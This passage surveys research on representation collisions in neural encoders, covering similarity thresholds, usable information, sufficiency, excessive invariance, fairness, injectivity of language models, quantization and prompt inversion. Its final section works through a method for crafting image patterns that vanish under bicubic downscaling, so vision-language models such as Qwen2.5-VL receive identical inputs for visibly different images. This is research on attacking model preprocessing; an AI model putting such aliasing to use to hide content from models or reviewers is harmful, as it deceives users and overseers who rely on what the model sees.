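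Crowding in real embeddings is less regular. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reviews evidence that a few unusually large entries can dominate the cosine. It also cites later work in which the vectors form clusters and are spread more evenly within them than the overall figures suggest.

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested six widely used text encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs, comparing their cosine similarities with human ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The encoders ranked the pairs almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 with the human ratings. But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, while a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of all pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another.

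For each encoder, Tacheny then fitted an increasing function that converts its cosines to the human scale. Before conversion, people had also rated at least 0.8 for between 29.0% and 73.4% of the pairs that an encoder accepted at a threshold of 0.8. After conversion, the share was between 78.9% and 85.9% for every encoder. Some disagreement between encoders remained, because increasing functions preserve order and two encoders ordered between 8.0% and 14.8% of the combinations of two pairs in opposite ways. The new scale also depended on the ratings used to fit it, and its values shifted on two collections that people had rated under other instructions.

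Such a conversion makes a threshold easier to interpret, but it doesn't move any vectors, so a head can separate the same inputs as before. Human ratings of overall similarity may also have little to do with the application's task, since a medical classifier, for example, may depend on a detail that most people would ignore.

Image encoders have the same problem. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of CLIP. Similarities between images and texts stayed about the same across versions, but similarities between images did not. Developers may therefore need to adjust their threshold for near-colliding images even when they replace one CLIP model with another. Within a single model, image vectors and text vectors also occupy separate regions, so a similarity of 0.3 can be high for an image and a caption but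 very low for two images.

### Differences that a head cannot use

Two vectors may differ by too little for the difference to be useful. To separate the scores of two vectors z and z′ by 1, a linear head needs a weight vector with a length of at least 1/‖z − z′‖, which is about 71 for unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9999. Large weights also amplify any other variation in the same direction, including noise.

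Camera noise or random cropping can add errors to a representation. If the errors in every entry are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best possible accuracy in telling apart two vectors a distance δ apart is Φ(δ/(2σ)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With σ = 0.01, a classifier can still tell apart a pair with a similarity of 0.95 almost perfectly, but its accuracy on a pair with a similarity of 0.9999 can't exceed 76%.

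Having too little training data has a similar effect. When the centres of two classes are only one standard deviation apart in 1,000 dimensions, the optimal classifier errs about 31% of the time. By Turgeman and Tirer's formula, a classifier that estimates the centres from ten examples per class errs about 49% of the time, barely better than guessing. With 10,000 examples per class, the error falls to about 32%.

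Mutual information does not register these limits, because it assumes that a head can compute anything. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* replaces it with a quantity that depends on the heads available. Let V be the set of heads that an application can use, z the representation and y the correct label. H_V(y | z) is the lowest average value of −log₂ p(y) that any head in V can achieve, where p(y) is the probability it gives to the correct label. H_V(y) is the same minimum for heads that receive no input. The usable information is the difference:

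I_V(z → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | z).

If V contains every possible function, this equals the mutual information.

The definition gives a simple result for one near collision. Two vectors a distance δ apart have opposite labels and are equally common. V contains the linear heads whose weights have a length of at most B, with scores converted to probabilities in the usual way. The best head points its weights along the difference and puts its threshold halfway, which yields

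1 − log₂(1 + e^(−Bδ/2)) bits.

For a similarity of 0.9999, this is 0.05 bits if B is 10, 0.42 bits if B is 100 and 0.999 bits if B is 1,000. The mutual information is one bit in all three cases. If the vectors are equal, both quantities are zero for every B.

Processing can increase usable information, as in the encrypted text example. Here, multiplying all vectors by 100 before they reach the head would raise the usable information for B = 10 from 0.05 to 0.999 bits.

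Usable information can also be estimated from examples. The paper proves an upper bound on the error that typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes about four times as many examples. Richer sets of heads tend to need more data because they can more easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

An average over many inputs can hide a problem with one pair. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single inputs, which compares the probability that a head gives the correct label with and without the input. The value is negative when the input lowers that probability. Suppose two labels are equally common. A head that gives the correct one a probability of 0.1 then scores log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.3 bits. If two inputs with opposite labels have the same representation, their values add up to at most zero,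 because any gain on one is at least offset by a loss on the other. If their representations are only nearly identical, the total can be positive when the head's weights are large enough.

Li and colleagues took the What'sUp left/right photographs that CLIP could not sort and tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on them. This vision-language model uses the same frozen CLIP image encoder, and it answered correctly for 99.0% of the photographs. However, LLaVA receives the patch vectors, while CLIP's own classifier uses the pooled embedding. The result therefore shows that the encoder preserved the objects' positions at the patch stage, but not that a better head could recover them from the pooled embedding.

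They also adapted LLaVA to produce a single vector for each photograph and compared these vectors with those of the captions. Accuracy was 97.1% when the prompt included the question about left and right, and 49.5% without it. The patch vectors were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the later stages extracted from them.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, apply the same idea to comparing two encoders. A richer set of functions can make the two encoders' representations count as equivalent, because it can convert one into the other. For two inputs to the same encoder, a richer set of heads has the opposite effect, because it can separate more pairs.

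### One head and all heads

Knowing a particular head's margin and Lipschitz constant is enough to calculate a distance within which all vectors get the same decision. No such distance holds for all heads, because for any two unequal vectors, some head separates them. Claiming that two inputs with nearly equal representations will be treated the same therefore requires information about the head, which is unnecessary when the representations are equal.

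A claim can cover many heads at once if there is a limit on how fast their scores can change. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) considers all heads that have bounded Lipschitz constants and at least a specified margin on certain labelled examples. Its method labels a new input only if all these heads agree, and otherwise abstains. Suppose every head has a margin of at least 5 on a labelled dog, and the margin can fall by at most 12 per unit of distance from that example. At a distance of 0.3, the margin is still at least 5 − 3.6 = 1.4, so all the heads classify the input as a dog. At 0.5, the margin could be as low as −1, so some heads might classify it differently.

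Someone who finds that two images have a similarity of 0.99 under a public encoder usually doesn't know either figure for the products that use that encoder. The finding may still be a good reason to test a product on both images, but it can't replace the test.

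## When treating two inputs alike is correct

Every useful classifier treats some different inputs alike. A dog detector gives the same answer for millions of different photographs, so an encoder can give some of them the same vector without making the detector worse. Whether it is correct to treat two particular inputs alike depends on what the application should do with each of them.

### Sufficient representations

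*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) turns this idea into a definition. A task consists of a probability distribution over inputs and labels and a loss function, which measures how bad each answer is. A best answer for an input is one with the lowest expected loss. A representation is Bayes-sufficient if some head that receives only the representation can give a best answer for every input, except perhaps for a set of inputs with probability zero.

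If each input has only one best answer, it is correct to treat inputs with the same vector alike only if they have the same best answer. If some inputs have several equally good answers, all the inputs with the same vector must have at least one best answer in common. Checking each pair of inputs isn't enough. If the best answers for three inputs are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, each pair has an answer in common, but no answer is best for all three.

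A sufficient representation may separate inputs that the task doesn't require it to distinguish. The brightness encoder is sufficient for a switch that turns on street lamps below a set brightness, but it gives dusk and midnight different vectors, though the lamps should be on at both. Sevetlidis calls a representation minimal if it carries no more information than the best answers, which for the lamps is a single bit.

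### What a merger costs

Suppose two equally common medical scans share a vector. The correct label is "positive" with probability 0.9 for the first scan and 0.2 for the second. Given the shared vector, the probability of "positive" is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, so the best head predicts "positive". It is wrong in 10% of cases with the first scan and 80% of cases with the second, or 45% overall. If the vectors differed, a head could predict "positive" for the first scan and "negative" for the second, which would lower the error rate to (10% + 20%)/2 = 15%.

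Suppose another application uses the same encoder for a different diagnosis, which is positive with probability 0.9 for both scans. Giving the scans the same vector doesn't raise the error rate here, because the best head would be wrong 10% of the time even if the vectors differed.

Suppose two inputs are equally common and have probabilities p and q of being positive. Merging them raises the lowest possible error rate only if p and q lie on opposite sides of ½. If p is above ½ and q is below it, the increase is the smaller of p − ½ and ½ − q. In the first example, the error rate rises by 0.3, from 15% to 45%.

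If the second scan in that example makes up 1% of the pair's cases, the merger adds only 0.6 percentage points to the overall error rate, but the head is still wrong on 80% of the second scan's cases.

For tasks with a numerical answer, *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the smallest achievable worst-case error is half the largest difference between the correct answers for any two inputs with the same representation. If chest X-rays of a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old have the same vector, the age estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 55, which is wrong by 25 years for both patients.

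Whether merging two inputs does harm also depends on the loss function. Sevetlidis considers two inputs that are positive with probabilities 0.55 and 0.95. A classifier that only has to name the more likely class can merge them safely, because it answers "positive" for both. If an application has to report the probability and the inputs are equally common, the best single report is 0.75, and merging raises the expected squared error by 0.2² = 0.04. Merging also does harm if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed case, because "positive" is then the best answer only above a probability of 0.9, and the inputs need different answers.

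To compare these requirements, Sevetlidis built artificial data in which each input has one of two signs and one of five levels. The sign determines which class is more likely, and the level determines how likely that class is, from 55% to 95%. A representation that keeps only the sign permits the same classification error (25%) as one that keeps both, but its average log loss is higher (0.562 instead of 0.504). Adding an irrelevant variable with seven values to the representation that keeps both changes neither figure in principle. But heads trained on 10,000 examples had a slightly higher log loss with it (0.507) because they had to estimate probabilities for 70 combinations instead of 10.

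### Tasks that the encoder's makers did not foresee

An encoder's makers cannot check sufficiency for every later use, because they do not know what those uses will be. *Beyond Task Success* therefore defines the requirement for a list of future tasks. Two inputs are equivalent for the list if every task on it requires the same output for both. If the encoder merges only equivalent inputs, an unrestricted head can perform each task exactly. If it merges two inputs that are not equivalent, no head can perform every task exactly on data that include both.

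Suppose the inputs are photographs of a red lizard, a green lizard, a red car and a green car. For the task "Is it an animal?" an encoder may give both lizards one vector and both cars another. If an application later also needs the colour, the encoder has to give all four photographs different vectors. Adding a task can split these groups but never merge them, and 20 yes-or-no tasks can require as many as 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different vectors.

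Whether giving two different inputs x and x′ the same representation is harmful depends on both the encoder and the task. For any such pair, some tasks require the same answer for both inputs, while others, such as deciding whether an input is exactly x, require different answers. The same collision can therefore be useful in one product and dangerous in another.

An encoder's performance on its training task is a poor guide to how useful it will be for later applications. *Beyond Task Success* compared encoders trained only on an original task with encoders that had also learned to preserve distinctions that certain future tasks might need. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained new heads on a few labelled examples. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, nine matched pairs of encoders differed by only 0.0036 on average on the original task, but the encoders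 with the additional training scored 0.17 higher on the new tasks.

The additional training did not help everywhere. On Shapes3D, a collection of computer-drawn objects, all encoders achieved 100% accuracy on the original task, but those with the additional training scored lower on new tasks (0.604 compared with 0.641). This gap nearly vanished when the heads had plenty of labelled data. The additional training had therefore probably made the relevant differences harder to learn from a few examples, rather than causing the encoders to merge many inputs that the tasks needed to separate.

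The researchers also applied reversible changes of coordinates to the vectors. Applying the same change to every input left the score at about 0.41. Applying a different change to each input reduced it to 0.015, even though no information was lost, and undoing the changes restored the score. A head can fail because the vectors don't encode information consistently across inputs, even when the encoder has no harmful collisions.

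Sevetlidis ran a related experiment on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, covering 277 species in 106 genera and 40 families. He started from a pretrained image encoder and trained versions of it to recognise either families or species, representing each image with 512 or 64 numbers. He then froze each version and trained linear heads to predict both family and species.

| Training of the encoder | Numbers per image | Family accuracy | Species accuracy |
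|---|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining only | 512 | 74.6% | 46.2% |
| Families | 512 | 78.9% | 42.9% |
| Families | 64 | 82.3% | 31.5% |
| Species | 512 | 78.1% | 54.2% |
| Species | 64 | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Training the 64-number encoder on families made families easier to recognise and species harder. The encoder's small size alone does not explain the loss of species information, since the 64-number encoder trained on species kept much more of it. Sevetlidis points out that a linear head may also fail because the information is present in a form it cannot extract, so the drop in species recognition does not prove that photographs of different species have identical vectors.

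### Excessive invariance

In 2018 Jacobsen and colleagues distinguished nuisance changes to an input, which leave its correct label the same, from semantic changes, which alter that label. An oracle, such as a human judge, determines the correct label. A classifier is excessively invariant if its output stays the same under a semantic change. Their invertible network was an extreme example, because they could replace almost all of a picture's content without changing any of the network's 1,000 class scores.

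"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" argues that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, leads networks to ignore features that matter to the label. Cross-entropy rewards a network for predicting the label, so once one feature predicts it perfectly, using others brings no further reward. To test this, the researchers altered MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one version, they added a single pixel whose position revealed the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images, but it misclassified 73.8% of the test images, which lacked the pixel. In another version, each digit had its own background texture during training and a random one in the test. The error rate reached 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing among ten digits.

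In Sevetlidis's terms, a representation that keeps only the added pixel is sufficient for the training data. It represents a 3 and a 5 identically if they have the same added pixel, but no such pair occurs in training. Sufficiency therefore depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the task, and representing two inputs identically can become harmful when that distribution changes.

Jacobsen and colleagues proposed a different loss. A second classifier is trained to predict the label from the numbers that the main network does not use to classify, while the main network is trained both to classify and to prevent that prediction. With the same invertible architecture, the new loss reduced the test error from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel version and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture version. These error rates are still high for MNIST.

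### The trade-off with sensitivity

At the time, most research on classifier errors dealt with the opposite fault, excessive sensitivity, in which an attacker's change is too small to alter the correct label but still changes the classifier's decision. The standard defence trains the classifier to give the same answer for every input within a distance ε of a training example. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that this defence can make classifiers more vulnerable to changes in an input's meaning.

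Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explained why training a classifier to ignore all changes up to a fixed size ε can cause errors. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters an image's correct label. If ε is larger than ε*, the classifier learns to ignore a change that it should notice. If ε is smaller, it may still react to larger changes that don't matter. No choice of ε avoids both faults when some image with the same label is farther away than one with a different label, which is normal for simple distances between pixels. For example, removing a small object can change the label but alters few pixels, while shifting the whole picture slightly keeps the label but alters many.

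A better distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task. If a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, one labelled example per class would be enough for a perfect classifier, which would give each new image the label of its nearest example.

The researchers tested the trade-off on MNIST because no other image task had classifiers that resisted fairly large changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program found a similar training image of a different digit, aligned the two with small rotations and shifts, and altered the test image to look more like the other, within a fixed limit. The researchers also altered some digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of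 them agreed on a new label.

When the program could change a small number of pixels by any amount, it succeeded on 55 of the 100 digits, changing about 26 pixels on average. Of the digits that people now labeled differently, an undefended network gave the new label for 80%, and the five defended networks gave it for between 27% and 58%.

One classifier came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, its decision was correct and would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the people's labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched the people's labels only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it depended on the assumption that changes of this size never alter the right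 answer.

Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, though networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended network. These results concern the networks' final decisions on a simple image dataset. Tramèr and colleagues note that other researchers found the opposite pattern inside networks, where robust training made it harder to find images with different labels but similar internal representations. The trade-off is therefore not direct evidence of collisions in an encoder.

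Some later studies examine particular kinds of change instead of a single distance. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), networks designed to respond consistently to rotation are much less vulnerable to geometric attacks that exploit invariance. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) presents a method that searches for changes to which a single unit in a network does not respond, without researchers having to specify them in advance. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a way to calculate how far an image can move along a described direction, such as colour, texture or background, before the predicted class changes. Users still have to decide whether an invariance is desirable. A certificate that colour does not affect the answer is reassuring for a program that recognises cars, but it reveals a fault in one that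 sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

### Can a shared vector justify equal treatment?

When the inputs describe people, the claim that an application ought to treat equal representations equally resembles a well-known principle of fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects this to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. Formally, let M(x) be the probability distribution over outcomes for person x, and d(x, y) a measure of how different two people are for the task at hand. The condition is

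D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is, for example, the total variation distance. Two people with d(x, y) = 0 must have the same chances of every outcome.

A shared representation can help put this principle into practice. Dwork and colleagues point out that if a mapping satisfies the condition, so does any further processing of its output. Their example, from a 2010 newspaper report, is an advertising network that used people's browsing, location and shopping habits to put each of them in one of 66 groups. Capital One used a person's group to decide which credit card to offer them. The group works like a representation with 66 possible values, and Capital One's rule works like a head. If the network assigns people to groups fairly, the offers are fair by the same measure whatever rule Capital One uses, as long as the company has no other information about them.

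Developers can also use mergers to remove a trait that should not matter. If two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name always have the same vector, no head that receives only the vector can favour one name over the other. Sevetlidis's paper on the fibre criterion lists several ways to train for such invariances, including domain-adversarial training, which favours representations that predict the label but not the input's source. Leaving a trait out of the data is less reliable. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) warns that a postal code can be a proxy for ethnicity, so two applicants who differ in both may still have different vectors when ethnicity is left out.

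In these examples, somebody has decided on independent grounds which people count as alike, and the encoder applies that decision. Dwork and colleagues want the similarity measure to be public and open to revision, and they expect that usually a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. The equivalence classes of a pretrained encoder usually result from its architecture, training data and loss, not from a decision about who is alike.

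Using the encoder's own distance, d(x, y) = ‖f(x) − f(y)‖, would make the argument circular. Every application that receives only the vector treats people with equal vectors equally, so it would pass the test on those pairs whatever information the encoder had discarded. If an encoder for medical records ignores penicillin allergies, two patients who differ only in that allergy have the same vector, and a system that prescribes penicillin to both would count as fair.

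The condition also sets only an upper limit on differences in treatment, and never requires an application to treat people differently because their needs differ. Dwork and colleagues note that a classifier that gives everyone the same chances always satisfies the condition, so they combine it with a separate measure of usefulness. Scores based on consistency alone don't require different treatment either. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) describes one that rates a model as fairer the less its predictions respond to changes in the input, so a model that ignores its input is rated perfectly fair. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) cites recent work on measures that go beyond consistency.

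A single encoder also cannot supply the right distance for every task. A red lizard should be closer to a green lizard than to a red car for recognising animals, but closer to the red car for recognising colours, and no single distance satisfies both requirements.

Getting a suitable measure of similarity from people is also difficult. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) asks how similar two job applicants are if both have a year of experience but one has a bachelor's degree and the other a master's. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests that choosing the measure may require sociologists, lawyers and specialists in the field, and proposes asking a panel to rate only a small sample of pairs. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) estimate a distance from answers to simpler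 questions, such as whether one person is more similar to a second or to a third.

Their method learns how much weight to give to differences between people's features. If a developer used an encoder's vectors as the features, two people with the same vector would have a distance of zero under every weighting, even if the panel judged them to be very different. To distinguish them, the developer would have to give the method information from outside the representation.

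A system's developers can also choose another encoder or collect more information, so a head's inability to distinguish two people doesn't justify treating them the same.

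## Whether exact collisions occur in real models

Shared representations matter in practice only if real encoders produce them. Two mathematical arguments imply that image encoders must, while a theorem implies that language models almost never do. These results are compatible because they concern different inputs, different stages of a system and different kinds of numbers.

### More pixel values than outputs

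Suppose an encoder maps each image to a single number that varies continuously with the pixel values. If image A has output 0 and image B has output 1, we can change A gradually into B along two routes that share only A and B. The output must pass through ½ on each route, so there are two different images with output ½, which form an exact collision.

The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this to more outputs. Under the theorem, a continuous map from the surface of a ball in n + 1 dimensions to n numbers gives the same result for some pair of opposite points. ImageBind's encoder receives 150,528 numbers and returns 1,024. If any 1,025 pixel values of a photograph vary over a sphere around their present values, some pair of opposite points has the same pooled embedding. The sphere can have any size that keeps the values within range, so every open region of the space of images, however small, contains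 collisions. Retraining the encoder cannot change this, because the argument requires only that the encoder is continuous.

The argument requires pixel values that vary continuously, but image files contain whole numbers from 0 to 255. The opposite points on the sphere usually don't have whole-number coordinates, and rounding them could give them different vectors. For whole-number inputs, even a single output can give every image a different value. An encoder could write each pixel value with three digits, so that 100, 90 and 110 become 100090110, although a whole picture would need a number with 451,584 digits.

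### More images than stored vectors

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the possible pictures and vectors can be counted. With 8 bits per value, the cropped picture takes 150,528 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits, so there are 2¹²⁰⁴²²⁴ possible pictures. A vector of 1,024 numbers with 32 bits each takes 32,768 bits, so there are at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ vectors. Each vector that the encoder produces therefore represents, on average, at least 2¹¹⁷¹⁴⁵⁶ pictures, a number with more than 350,000 digits.

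Counting proves that some images collide, but it does not identify which ones. Nearly all possible images look like television static, but some recognisable ones must collide too. If a photograph's values all lie between 0 and 254, adding either 0 or 1 to each value produces 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ versions that look the same to a person. That is still far more than the number of vectors, so some of these versions must share one. These collisions are harmless for nearly every task. Counting cannot prove that a picture of a lizard ever shares a vector with a picture of a racing car, because an encoder could map lizards and racing cars to separate sets of vectors.

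It also gives no reason to expect a collision in a collection of ordinary photographs. If an encoder assigned vectors at random, the probability that a trillion photographs included a colliding pair would be less than 1 in 10⁹⁸⁴⁰. Real encoders do not assign vectors at random, so their collisions depend on what they have learned to ignore.

Both arguments also depend on which stage of the system is examined. After its last block, ImageBind's encoder outputs 256 patch vectors of 1,280 numbers each, or 327,680 numbers in total. This is more than the cropped picture contains, so neither argument proves that any images collide at this stage.

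### Why language models give different prompts different vectors

A decoder-only language model, the type behind most chatbots, receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes the vector at each position from only the token there and the earlier ones, and it predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that with probability 1 no two different prompts have the same vector at the last position.

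The proof uses the squared distance between the vectors of two fixed prompts. This squared distance is a function h(θ) of all the model's parameters θ, and the prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0.

The components of the model are analytic functions, which means that near any point they equal a convergent power series. Polynomials and the exponential function are analytic. Adding, multiplying or composing analytic functions gives another analytic function, as does dividing by one that is never zero, so h is analytic. An analytic function like h is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on paper has no area.

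Suppose a model has only one parameter θ, and two prompts have the vectors θ² and θ + 2. The difference is

θ² − θ − 2 = (θ − 2)(θ + 1),

so the prompts collide only if θ is exactly 2 or exactly −1. If a program draws θ at random from a normal distribution, the probability of hitting either value is zero.

A single setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, Nikolaou and colleagues choose parameters that make the last vector depend only on the last token and its position. Otherwise, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts up to a maximum length, and the parameter settings that make each pair collide have no volume, so together these settings have no volume either.

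Each training step of gradient descent then replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. This step stretches or bends small regions of the parameter space without flattening them, except on a set of measure zero. In the model with one parameter, suppose a step multiplies θ by 0.9. θ would reach 2 only if it started at exactly 2.222…, which again has probability zero. By contrast, a step that rounded θ to the nearest whole number would send every value between 1.5 and 2.5 to 2.

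The theorem assumes that the initial parameters come from a continuous distribution, that training takes a finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, and that every component is analytic. GELU, a common activation function, is analytic, but ReLU isn't because it has a corner at zero. Someone can still produce a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same initial vector. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) proves a version of the theorem for each layer and warns that it doesn't cover some common practices, including gradient clipping and low-precision training.

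### Searches for collisions in trained models

The theorem guarantees only that the distance between two vectors is greater than zero, so Nikolaou and colleagues also measured distances in trained models. They took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, general web pages, computer code and a mixed collection called The Pile, and compared the last-position vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons in all. They tested GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories, some in several sizes, and counted any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision. They found no collisions at any layer they examined.

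The smallest distances were well above the threshold and generally grew from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. In Phi-4-mini, these distances were 0.014 and 9.020.

A random sample of texts might miss the ones most likely to collide. The researchers therefore took the ten prompts with the smallest distances, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. They report that they again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. They also found none after storing several models' parameters with 8 or 4 bits.

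They also recovered texts from vectors, using a program that works through a prompt from left to right and tries candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. The program needs the vectors at all positions of a layer, so the experiment does not show that anyone can efficiently recover a text from the last vector alone.

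Von Strauss repeated the search on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using another 100,000 texts. He compared the stored vectors bit for bit and found no collisions. He still found none after rounding each vector's entries to 8 bits, but after rounding them to 4 bits he found 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

The effect of rounding follows from the distance between the vectors. If the scale has steps of size δ, rounding moves each entry by at most δ/2, and a vector with d entries by at most √d δ/2. Two vectors can approach each other by at most twice this amount. They therefore remain different if their distance m satisfies

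√d δ < m.

Von Strauss set the scale for each layer by its largest entry. If that entry is 10, the scale runs from −10 to 10, in steps of 20/255 = 0.078 with 8 bits and 20/15 = 1.33 with 4 bits. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 entries, so √d is 64. The condition therefore guarantees that two vectors stay distinct if they are more than 5.0 apart with 8 bits, or more than 85 apart with 4 bits. With 4 bits, every entry between −0.67 and 0.67 becomes zero, so one unusually large entry can erase many small differences. Choosing a separate scale for each entry might cause fewer collisions.

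### How injectivity fits with finite storage

The dimension argument does not apply to these language models because their inputs are discrete. A prompt can contain the token "dog" or the token "cat", but nothing between them. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so each can have its own point in a space of real-number vectors.

The counting argument applies to the vectors that a computer stores. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last-position vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one token takes almost 17 bits, and specifying a prompt of 4,000 tokens takes more than 67,000 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of this length than possible vectors, so some prompts must share the same vector.

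This does not contradict the theorem, which describes a model that calculates with exact real numbers. Two prompts of 4,000 tokens may have exact vectors that differ only in the hundredth decimal place, and rounding can make the stored vectors equal. As with images, most of the possible prompts are meaningless sequences, and we can't tell by counting which ones collide. Von Strauss's tests at fixed lengths used prompts of 16 to 512 tokens, for which the possible vectors far outnumber the prompts. His searches and the earlier ones are good evidence that ordinary texts of moderate length rarely collide, but the searches cover only a tiny part of the possible prompts.

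Rounding can also lose information before the program stores a final vector. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. A program that repeatedly adds 1 in this format gets stuck at 256. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, use this effect to prove that transformers with finite-precision arithmetic cannot compute some functions of very long sequences. They also show that the order of additions can affect the result, so such a network's output may depend on the order of its inputs where the exact version's would not. These results do not measure how often trained models lose information, but they confirm that a property of the exact model need not carry over to the program that runs it.

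### When different vectors produce the same output

Even an injective encoder does not guarantee that a given head will treat two inputs differently. The closest two prompt representations after the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart, so a linear head with a weight vector of norm 5 would give those prompts scores that differ by at most 0.005.

Much larger differences can have little effect on a language model's later layers. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) took vectors from halfway through Mistral-7B and removed the 128 directions in which small changes most affect the model's loss. The next-token probabilities barely changed. They differed by 0.06 nats, which means that tokens drawn from the original probabilities lost about 6% of their probability on average (a geometric mean). Keeping only the top 128 directions changed the predictions far more, by 5 to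 10 nats across the newer models, which means that probabilities fell by a factor of at least 148 on the same average.

Sensitivity to small changes was thus a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole component. GPT-2 models showed the opposite pattern, so the result depends on the model. The altered vectors also may not be ones that any real prompt produces. But the experiment shows that the later layers can give almost the same output for two clearly different vectors, which injectivity does not prevent.

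### Collisions made by shrinking an image

Suppose a program halves the width of an image by averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels before the image reaches the encoder. The pairs (100, 100) and (90, 110) both become 100, so the encoder receives the same value for both.

Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to vision transformers, but even if it does, two images that become identical when shrunk before entering the model would still have the same representation.

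The difference between the two pairs is −10 times the pattern (1, −1), and averaging turns this pattern into zero. Many vision-language models shrink images by bicubic interpolation, which uses more pixels. At a ratio of 2, each output pixel is a weighted sum of eight neighbouring input pixels in a row. The weights are

−3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9, −3,

all divided by 256. The pattern (1, −1) does not vanish under these weights, but *Certified Interface Aliases* shows that (1, −3, 3, −1) does. Successive output pixels are two input pixels apart, so a suitably placed pattern meets the weights in only five positions. In the three positions where all four of its entries count, the sums are

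- −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0
- 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0
- 111 − 87 − 27 + 3 = 0

In the other two positions, only two entries count, and these sums are also zero. Multiplying the pattern by 20 gives changes of +20, −60, +60 and −20. Four grey pixels with the value 100 become 120, 40, 160 and 80. A person can see these as stripes, but the program shrinks the changed row to the same result as the original.

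The integer null space of a resizing program is the set of whole-number patterns that it turns into zero. The search must be restricted to whole numbers because pixel values are whole numbers. Cakiroglu and colleagues also tried 72 patterns calculated with real numbers and then rounded. About 1% of the output values still differed, and none of the patterns produced a collision.

The main test used pairs of 896 by 896 pixel images with horizontal bands made of the repeated pattern. One image in each pair had two bands and the other had three, so the correct answer to a question about the number of bands differed. The resizing program processes the rows before the columns, and the first step removes the bands completely. The model therefore receives exactly the same 448 by 448 picture for both images, which is the picture the plain background would have produced. The method also works for other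 shapes, such as the digits 3 and 8.

Preprocessing passed identical data to the model for both inputs in all 15 pairs made for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all 10 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and all 20 for VisualPRM-8B. VisualPRM-8B was the hardest target because it shrinks its nine tiles by a factor of 2 and its overview by a factor of 6. The pattern had to vanish under both reductions, which required changes of up to 140 brightness levels instead of 60.

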